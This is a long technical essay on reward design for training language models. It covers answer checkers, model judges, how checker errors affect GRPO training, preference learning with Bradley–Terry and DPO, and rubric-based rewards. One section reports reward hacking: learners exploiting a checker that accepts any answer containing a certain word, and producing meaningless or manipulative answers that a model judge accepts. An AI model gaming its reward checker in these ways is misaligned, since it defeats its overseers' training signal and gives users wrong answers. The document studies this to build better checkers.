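BEM depends less than F1 on having several reference answers. When Bulian and colleagues kept only one reference answer per question, BEM's estimates of the systems' accuracy fell by about four points and F1's by about seven and a half. BEM also worked fairly well on a harder set of questions, where the researchers agreed with 87% of its judgements on 300 answers.

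But it was trained on short phrases that systems had copied from passages. In a small experiment, it generally accepted the unsupported details that models may add when they write freely. This fault is tolerable when comparing systems, but a reward with the same fault would encourage a model to invent such details.

### A model judge with both answers in front of it

A general language model can make the comparison without special training if it gets a suitable instruction. Su and colleagues told their judge to compare the last step of a solution with the reference, to reply "YES" if they "match exactly", and to reply "NO" if they didn't or if the solution was unclear. Taken literally, this rejects 180 minutes for 3 hours. An instruction closer to answer equivalence could read:

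> Given the question, decide whether the new answer could replace the reference. Accept another name for the same thing, the same quantity in different units, and a number that agrees with the reference when rounded to the same precision. Reject the answer if it leaves out something the question asks for, adds a false statement, or offers several alternatives. Reply yes or no.

The ban on alternatives is there because a learner could otherwise list every plausible year and get credit for the right one.

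*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares such a judge with a rule-based checker. For a question about the work done in pushing a box, the reference was "4.9 J" and the learner wrote "4.9 N·m", which is equivalent. For a chemistry question, the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the learner gave the two pressures in a full sentence, the second as 26.32. The rule checker rejected both answers and the model checker accepted both. The model checker has 1.5 billion parameters and writes out some reasoning before its verdict. Ma and colleagues trained it on verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.0, because Gemini itself was too expensive to run on every answer. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, the model checker accepted 78.7% and the rule checker 22.2%. This comparison somewhat favours the model checker, since it was trained on Gemini's verdicts.

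For short answers, a strong model judge given a reference answer agrees closely with human judges. Huang and colleagues had two people mark 1,000 answers to maths and science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with them at a kappa of 0.93. Su and colleagues found kappas above 0.86 between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading model judges are worth only about two independent votes.

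The results are more mixed for long texts. Nagl lists a study of Swiss court headnotes (short statements of what a case decided) in which a model judge's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.26, the same as ROUGE-L. On Swiss law exams, a model judge given the professor's reference answer passed a statistical test of whether it could replace one of three experts, though those experts agreed with one another only moderately.

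### What wrong verdicts do to training

Suppose a checker rejects a correct answer with probability n and accepts a wrong one with probability f. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − n, and a wrong answer earns f. Training depends on the difference:

expected reward gap = (1 − n) − f = 1 − n − f

If a checker rejects 30% of correct answers (n = 0.3) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The gap is 0.6, instead of 1 with a perfect checker. If the errors are random, the learner still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

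Correct answers can become more common even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose the learner gets 10 answers in 100 right, and the checker accepts 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Then 9 of the 16 rewarded answers are wrong, but correct answers still become more common because the checker accepts 70% of them and only 10% of the wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how a checker's errors affect training with GRPO. The learner improves if the checker rewards correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, drifts if the two rates are equal, and gets worse if wrong answers are rewarded at a higher rate. They trained a small model to write Python programs, added artificial errors to the rewards, and found that learning changed direction where they had predicted.

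GRPO also divides the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, so two checkers with the same gap can have different effects. Suppose again that one answer in ten is correct. With n = 0.4 and f = 0, the gap after division is about 2.5. With n = 0 and f = 0.4, it is only about 1.2, because rewarding so many wrong answers raises the standard deviation. False acceptances should therefore do more harm than false rejections on hard questions. The coding experiments fit this prediction. At a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

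Random errors can leave a model worse off, although in theory they only slow learning and longer training makes up for them. Training has to stop at some point, and models differ in how much noise they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which left an average gap of only 0.2 between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers. One model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, although the gap was larger, at 0.4.

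The survey also gives error rates for real maths checkers, from which the gap follows.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected (n) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The first two come from the same maths test, and the third comes from different data with artificially corrupted wrong answers. So on ordinary maths with short answers, a rule checker can give a much clearer signal than a model judge.

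### The cost of rejecting correct answers

Rule checkers do worse as questions become more varied. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to questions from four maths training sets and tested three rule checkers on the answers from a strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and 22% on the hardest set. They also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A checker used in training can therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

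Their remedy was a hybrid checker, in which a model judge reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on maths questions, once with the rules alone and once with the hybrid. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which took about a quarter more training time. On general science questions, the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, and the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports, from training models with both kinds of checker, that a strong model checker matters most where answers are hard to verify.

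Rejecting many correct answers can have a surprisingly small effect on training. Ma and colleagues' rule checker rejected more than three quarters of the answers that Gemini marked correct, yet a model trained on its verdicts for 120 steps scored 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 60.1% for one trained with the model checker. If the rule checker accepted almost no wrong answers, its acceptance rate was still about 0.2 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which is enough to learn from. But the rule-trained model had stopped improving by about step 60, so a longer run might have widened the difference in scores.

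Su and colleagues compared a rule that looked for the reference inside the answer with a trained model checker, using questions from many university subjects. The two methods' results diverged over a longer run.

| Training questions | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the model checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

Random false rejections would slow the learner down but shouldn't make it steadily worse, so the rule was probably making systematic errors. The rule looks for the reference anywhere in an answer, so it also rewards answers that mention several possibilities, which may partly explain the decline. The same model marked the final test and produced the verdicts that the trained checker learned to copy, which weakens the comparison because the learner may partly have learned that model's preferences.

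A reward can favour the reference's form even when the checker is tolerant. Ma and colleagues deducted up to half a point from accepted answers, depending on how much their length differed from the reference's. They wanted to discourage long answers, but equivalent answers that were much shorter also lost marks.

### Errors that a learner can exploit

The most dangerous errors are systematic, and the average error rate doesn't reveal them. Suppose the earlier checker, with n = 0.3 and f = 0.1, accepts every wrong answer of one kind, which makes up a tenth of the learner's wrong answers, and rejects all other wrong answers. The accepted wrong answers always get a reward of 1, while correct answers get 0.7 on average. Training therefore makes these wrong answers more common than correct ones, and f rises from 0.1 towards 1 as they make up more of the learner's wrong answers. A lower n would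 not remove the problem, because the checker also accepts these answers on questions the learner can't solve.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the learner didn't exploit the word, presumably because a correct answer was then more likely to be accepted.

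Systematic false rejections are usually less harmful, since a learner whose answers in newton-metres are rejected can switch to joules. They do harm when they affect every answer to a question, because with GRPO the learner learns nothing from a question on which every answer scores 0. If rejections were independent and the false rejection rate n were 0.3, a checker would reject eight correct answers in a row less than once in ten thousand times. But Gupta and Joshi report that real failures cluster by question, although this may partly reflect how hard each question is.

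Huang and colleagues saw a learner exploit a real checker. They had given the small model judge in their hybrid extra training, after which it accepted 62% of the correct answers in a fixed set of difficult ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the judge worked less well as a reward. After about 450 rounds of training, the learner's reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as marked by GPT-4o, fell, because it had started giving answers with no meaningful content, some of which the judge accepted. The learner's best score before this was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone.

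A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how it will behave as a reward, because the learner will produce answers outside that set. Huang and colleagues tested checkers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. The untrained judge from their successful hybrid accepted many of them, so it may have avoided being exploited in training only because the learner never found them. Larger judges were fooled less often on average, but not reliably. Classifiers that give a verdict without writing any reasoning first did best, because this leaves less for a misleading answer to influence. When the researchers used one of these classifiers in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

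Another option is to train without a checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) objects that a model checker takes up memory during training and can be exploited, and instead trains the learner to make the reference answer more probable. This method matched or beat training with a model checker on several broad tests. It gives the learner no checker to exploit, but like RLPR it rewards the reference's own wording.

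### One reference, one path

A test suite runs a learner's code and checks what it does, so it can accept correct solutions that are written differently. But programmers usually write tests around one working solution, so the tests can still tie learners to that solution as a reference. For example, a test might call a function by the name the original programmer gave it, and fail a correct solution that uses another name.

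The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software repair tasks, rejected some correct solutions and accepted some wrong ones. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of the tasks they sampled, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Adding tests can reduce how often wrong repairs pass, but each new test might also reject a correct solution its author didn't think of.

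A reference is most useful to a judge that can't answer the question itself. Nagl cites evidence that model judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions the models can answer themselves. But a judge that can't answer the question is also the least able to recognise a good answer that differs from the reference. BenGER's judge had this problem with German case solutions.

In maths, the reference is normally just the final result. Two students can reach it by different methods, and a checker that compares only results will accept both answers. A legal opinion or historical explanation has no separate final result to compare, so its reference is one author's choice of issues, arguments and conclusion. A judge that checks whether another answer could replace that reference will mark down an equally good answer that makes different choices.

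## Choosing the better of two answers

A judge can read two answers to the same question and say which is better, instead of checking each against a reference. Nobody has to write a reference, and the judge can compare two legal opinions that reach opposite conclusions without assuming in advance that either conclusion is correct.

The usual argument for asking judges to compare is that people do it more reliably than they score. *Comparative judgement in education research* gives the example of weights. People's guesses at the weight of one object vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. It credits the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. What Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) actually provides is a way to turn comparisons into a scale. A judge who looks twice at the same sample of handwriting gets a slightly different impression each time. When two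 samples are close in quality, the impressions overlap and the judge sometimes prefers the worse one, so the rate of such reversals shows how far apart the samples are. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of every sample follow a bell curve of the same width, and the distance between two samples is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × z

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve where the area to its left equals the share of judgements favouring the first sample. If the judge prefers the first sample 76% of the time, z is 0.71 and the samples are 1.0 standard deviations apart.

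The idea that people compare answers better than they score them is more popular than the evidence justifies. According to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), advocates of the method in education rarely cite anyone but Thurstone and Donald Laming, a later psychologist who argued that all judgements are comparisons but also that they are "little better than ordinal". Thurstone's judges could take in a handwriting sample at a glance, but someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may judge each against a private standard instead. In 16 school assessment exercises, rankings based on comparisons had reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.99, which is higher than essay marking usually achieves. But each essay is read many times in these exercises and only once or twice in ordinary marking, and the extra readings may explain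 much of the difference.

A simpler reason to prefer comparisons is that a judge's strictness cancels out. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* points out that a consistently harsh or lenient judge will still put a pair in the right order. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores from people. They then used a program as the judge to remove human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better than scores on the simulated robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

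### Turning comparisons into a reward

Machine learning mostly uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score r and uses the logistic function to turn the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To train a reward model, the developer has it score both answers in a pair and then lowers this loss:

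loss = −ln P(the preferred answer beats the other)

Suppose the reward model gives answer a a score of 1.2 and answer b a score of 0.2. It predicts that a will win with probability 0.73. If the judge prefers a, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the judge prefers b, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap 2.7 times as strongly. If 73 judges in 100 prefer a, these effects balance and the gap stays at 1, so the gap reflects how often judges prefer one answer to the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a judge who couldn't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1. By choosing the better of two answers, that judge can still help train a model that scores single answers.

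People sometimes press the wrong button even when one answer is far better, and the plain formula then gives a large loss, such as 8 when the gap is 8. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers that loss to about 3. They counted half a vote for each clip when people called the two equally good, and left out pairs that people couldn't compare.

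### From verdicts to a trained summarizer

Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to language on a large scale, training models to summarize Reddit posts. They started with models that had already learned to summarize by imitation, then worked in three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Hired labellers saw two summaries of the same post, written by various versions of the model or by people. They first noted what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The full collection has 64,832 comparisons, most of them judged by one person.
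2. **Fit a reward model.** The researchers built the reward model from a copy of the imitation-trained model and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then shifted its scores so that the human-written references averaged 0.
3. **Train the learner.** The learner wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO made high-scoring summaries more probable.

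In the third step, the reward included a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

R = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the learner as it was before the step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the value they used, a summary loses about 0.35 points if the learner has become a thousand times more likely to write it. The penalty keeps the learner's summaries varied and close to the kind the reward model was trained on. That matters because too much training against a reward model makes the summaries worse.

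Developers can repeat the three steps, collecting new comparisons as the learner changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start, a learner playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best possible learner under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). Rearranging this equation gives the reward in terms of the learner's own probabilities, as β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can therefore use the learner's probabilities in the loss and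 train directly on the comparisons. For example, if β is 0.1 and the learner has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the gap in reward is 0.14 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the PPO method on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which doesn't include verdicts on the new kinds of answer the learner starts to write.

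### Summaries that beat the references

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between each model's summaries and the human-written references. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer, but after a correction for length the 6.7-billion model still won about 65% of the time. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of seven, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an imitation-trained model of the same size. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts.

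Two things weaken the comparison with imitation. The test used the same signal as the training, human approval, so a fault that labellers overlook would escape both. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this general difficulty. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers couldn't afford as many hours of written demonstrations, so the result doesn't establish that comparing answers is a better use of a labeller's time than writing demonstrations.

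The evidence against ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, is stronger. The researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or, in other tests, on a reward model. With ROUGE, quality as judged by people peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on comparisons, which is no better than chance. The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. It could also detect differences that barely affect word overlap. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

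### Criteria written for each pair

The loss has changed little since then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. The source of the verdicts has changed more. Model judges now supply many of them, including those for the 66,000 pairs used to train DeepSeek-R1's reward model, and some developers have stopped training reward models.

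*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model as the judge. The judge first lists the differences in substance between two answers. Following a general guideline, it then writes weighted criteria that fit those differences and compares the answers on each criterion, giving a score from −2 to 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| Gets events and dates right | 5 | −1 |
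| Explains how the causes are connected | 3 | +2 |
| Is easy to follow | 2 | 0 |

The weighted average, calculated separately, is (−5 + 6 + 0)/10 = +0.1, so A wins narrowly. In the benchmark tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two verdicts agree.

Comparing every answer with every other during training would take a lot of computation, since a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs. Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer from the group at random and compare the other 15 with it. They also add points when an answer meets a requirement that a program can check without comparing answers, such as a word limit, and subtract points when it doesn't.

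The system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks of preference judgements, compared with 84.3 for the best open reward model, but its judge was far larger. When both used the same eight-billion-parameter model, the averages were 82.6 and 77.6, even though the reward model had trained on 26 million pairs. The system still uses human preferences, because the researchers improved its guideline by testing edits against about 2,000 pairs that people had labelled.

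The experiments also test whether a model judges better by comparing answers than by scoring them one at a time. A version that scored them one at a time averaged 86.1. Comparing did about six points better on a varied set of everyday requests in Chinese, but less than one point better on JudgeBench, which tests complex reasoning. Comparison may therefore help most where quality is a matter of taste. Writing the criteria from the question alone lowered the score on one benchmark from 90.7 to 86.2.

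When the system provided the reward during training, the model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when a trained reward model provided it. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing, and one of the other scores fell. The judge also needed 128 GPUs, and scoring the answers took 45% of each training step's time, more than writing them did.

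### The better of two wrong answers

Adding 100 to every score for a question doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't affect predictions about which answer will win. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best learner under the drift penalty either. Comparisons therefore determine a question's scores only up to an added constant. They can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is acceptable.

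Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and the learner gives two dates for it, "1933" and "1832". A judge will prefer "1933", and if these are the only answers in the group, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1. A correctness checker would reward neither. The preference therefore teaches the learner a wrong date, although learning from the better of two weak drafts may be real progress when the task is an essay.

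Some evidence suggests that the quality of both answers matters. *AIR* (2025) compares training on pairs of good answers with training on pairs of poor ones, keeping the score gaps within pairs similar. With DPO, pairs whose better answer had scored at least 8 gave overall results 9.35 points higher than pairs whose better answer had scored 6 or less. The loss does not distinguish a pair scored 9 and 7 from a pair scored 3 and 1, so the developer has to select the good pairs before training.

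One remedy is to let the judge reject both answers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this choice to the model and fixes its score at 0. The probability of choosing A then becomes

P(A) = e^r(A) / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. Take the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, then lower both by 3.

| Scores of A and B | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Judge rejects both |
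|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| −1.8 and −2.8 | 13% | 5% | 82% |

The gap is 1 in both rows, so judges still choose A 2.7 times as often as B. The two rows would look the same in ordinary comparisons, but they differ in how often the judge rejects both answers. A score above 0 now means that the judge is more likely to accept the answer than reject it. However, strictness no longer cancels out, because a harsh judge will reject more pairs. The judge also needs to know what is acceptable, since someone who doesn't know when the bridge opened may well accept 1933.

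Another remedy is to compare every answer with an anchor, a fixed answer already approved by a person. An answer that beats the anchor should also be acceptable, and it can win with a different argument, which an equivalence check wouldn't allow. But an answer that loses to an excellent anchor may still be acceptable, and somebody has to supply an anchor for each question. The randomly chosen anchor in the Open Rubric System reduces the number of comparisons, but if the whole group of answers is wrong, the anchor is wrong too, so beating it doesn't show that an answer is acceptable.

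### A verdict without a reason

Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven labellers split four to three between two summaries of a woman's post. She was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared that she would cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. The first summary covered both worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. The majority chose the first. A label for that choice records which summary won, but not that the summary contained a mistake or that its coverage made up for it.

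The reward model has to infer the reason for a preference from many such labels, and it can infer the wrong one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that it may learn to favour longer or more polite answers instead of better ones. Stiennon and colleagues saw signs of this. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only about 63% of the time. The labels themselves can also favour the wrong answer, since a labeller may prefer one that is confident but false.

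Comparing two answers one criterion at a time shows why the better one won. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares legal answers based on supplied documents in a strict order. If the documents contain the answer, the responses are compared first on whether they attempt one, then on whether the documents support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete, and the first difference decides the winner. If the documents don't contain the answer, a response that declines to give one beats a response that tries, so the better of two wrong answers no longer wins by default. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, each with a record of what decided it. The researchers discarded the rest, which were ties.

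For the wedding post, the second summary is better under a rule that puts accuracy before completeness, while the first is better under weights that favour coverage. Written criteria let a developer see which priority was used and change it, but they don't settle which is right. They may also not be the judge's real reasons. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may form an overall preference as soon as it sees both answers, and it could then write criteria that suit the answer it prefers.

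### When judges want different things

Labellers in three well-known projects agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, according to Casper and colleagues. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which more votes can reduce. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But some people want different answers, and a majority vote then ignores the minority's preferences.

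Training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a small majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between the answers is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Under the formula behind DPO, with β = 0.05, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(0.41/0.05), or more than 3,000, so users who want the long answer would hardly ever get it.

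The scores can also fail to represent any of the judges. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit gives the answers equal scores, as if people had no preference, though every judge has a clear favourite. Thurstone saw a related danger, and thought it safe to pool a group's judgements only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

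Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Casper and colleagues imagine a judge who always values action A at 1. The judge values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks it and values it at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average. Scores would show this, but people find them harder to give consistently.

Scoring each criterion separately can at least show why two people prefer different answers. If they agree that A is more accurate and B is easier to read, they differ only in how much weight they give each criterion, and a developer could use different weights for different users. If they disagree about which answer is accurate, more checking may settle it. Other methods model each judge separately, but Casper and colleagues argue that none of them can align one system with groups whose views conflict. An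 "acceptable or not" label sometimes avoids the conflict, because two people with different favourites may still accept both answers. A developer could then reward both answers equally and let users say which kind they want.

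## Scoring an answer against written criteria

A judge can also score one answer on its own using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted. The judge checks each answer against the list, so it doesn't need a second answer or a reference, and it can give every answer in a group a low score if none is good.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three forms of rubric. For the question "Why did the Roman Republic fall?", they might look like this:

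| Form | The judge's task | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Rate the whole answer from 1 to 10 | 7 |
| Analytic | Rate accuracy, explanation and clarity from 1 to 5 each | 4, 3, 5 |
| Atomic (yes or no) | Does the answer mention the civil wars? Does it explain why soldiers were loyal to their generals? Are its dates right? | Yes, no, yes |

The survey treats holistic scoring as a forerunner of rubrics, because a single mark doesn't show what an answer did well or badly. Rubrics can cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. A pupil who turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would lose marks if the rubric included a criterion for the method.

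According to Nagl, judges agree more often on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, partly because coarse labels discard information. For example, two judges who would give an explanation 3 and 4 out of 5 may both answer yes to "Does it explain the causes?" and so agree without either changing their opinion. Splitting criteria into ever smaller items doesn't always help either.

### From verdicts to a reward

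Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn yes-or-no verdicts into a reward with a weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a question has.

Exact match is a rubric with a single criterion, "The answer is identical to the reference", which has a weight of 1. The formula then gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. An equivalence check also has a single criterion, "The answer could replace the reference".

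With more criteria, the weights matter. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). An answer earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. Suppose the question asks for the most sensitive test for a stone in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. The first two criteria below follow examples in the paper, and the other two are illustrative.

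| Criterion | Label | Weight | Score if the answer misses only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a non-contrast helical CT scan | Essential | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Explains that CT detects stones of varying sizes and compositions | Important | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Adds detail about how the scan works | Optional | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Avoids claiming that the scan needs an injected dye | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The weights add up to 2.9, so an answer that misses only the important item scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, and one that misses only the essential item scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

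Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics are useful for training mainly because they give partial credit. When a strict checker would give every sampled answer 0, a rubric can still score an answer that meets three criteria higher than one that meets only one.

However, partial credit for avoiding mistakes can make a blank answer score higher than a real attempt. A blank answer scores 0.9/2.9, or 0.31, because it contains no false claim that the scan needs a dye. An answer that explains what CT can detect, but names the wrong test and wrongly mentions a dye, scores only 0.24. GRPO would then favour the blank answer.

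### Good points that make up for an error

In a weighted average, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. For example, one answer to the question about the stone might give only the right test, which meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall. Another might wrongly name ultrasound as the most sensitive test, but explain what CT detects, describe how the scan works and avoid the pitfall by not mentioning a dye. Both would score 1.9/2.9, because the important and optional criteria together weigh as much as the essential one, so GRPO would not favor the correct answer.

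One question in the paper's medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood. In the reference answer, the total requirement is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the starting dose), three important ones, one optional one and a pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

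Suppose one answer recommends a starting dose of 500 milliequivalents, which is an overdose, but meets every other criterion. It scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another recommends the right dose but misses two important items: it doesn't write out the calculation or explain why the first dose is only part of the total. It scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. If these were the only answers in a group, GRPO would make the answer with the overdose more probable.

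The instructions Gunjal and colleagues gave to the model that wrote their medical rubrics call an answer "invalid" if it lacks an essential item. The weighted average doesn't enforce this. One way to enforce it is a gate, a condition that an answer must meet before any other points count:

r(x, y) = g(x, y) · Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where g is 1 if the answer meets every essential criterion and 0 otherwise. The overdose now scores 0 and the brief correct answer keeps its 0.74.

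Gates remove partial credit, which helps the learner most early in training, when few answers meet every essential criterion. They also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails each of the two essential items 10% of the time, independently, a perfect answer scores 0 in 19% of cases. Under the weighted average, one such mistake would lower its score by only 0.19 points.

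In a softer version, a developer caps the score of an answer that misses an essential item, say at 0.3, so that bad answers can still get different scores. Another softer version makes one criterion a prerequisite for a second, so that explaining the dose earns points only if the dose is right. A developer could also rank answers with the right dose first by giving the dose more weight than all the other criteria combined, but only one criterion in a rubric can have that much weight.

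Law examiners have a similar problem with what Nagl calls cardinal errors, mistakes so basic that one alone may justify failing a script. The German literature recommends that marking sheets define these errors in advance and deduct points for them or lower the calculated grade, but examiners disagree about which errors belong on the list. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The examiners gave three judgments written by language models only 8 to 37 points out of 100 and failed them all for cardinal errors. A model that marked the same judgments, using the examiners' criteria and a correct analysis of the case, awarded each of them at least 85. Nobody tested whether a gate would have made the grading model fail them too, which would require it to notice the errors.

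### Training with rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as a reward on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A language model wrote a rubric for each question after reading it and a reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. The researchers instructed the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and the average was 7.5. About 31% of the medical criteria were essential and 13% were pitfalls.

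The learner was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per question, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several rewards:

- **Direct score.** The judge sees the question and the answer and gives an overall mark from 1 to 10.
- **Score with a reference.** The judge also sees a reference answer and marks the learner's answer by how well it compares.
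- **Generic rubric.** The judge checks every answer against the same four criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, concision and usefulness.
- **Explicit aggregation.** The judge gives a yes or no on each criterion in the question's own rubric, and a program calculates the weighted average.
- **Implicit aggregation.** The judge reads the question's rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10.

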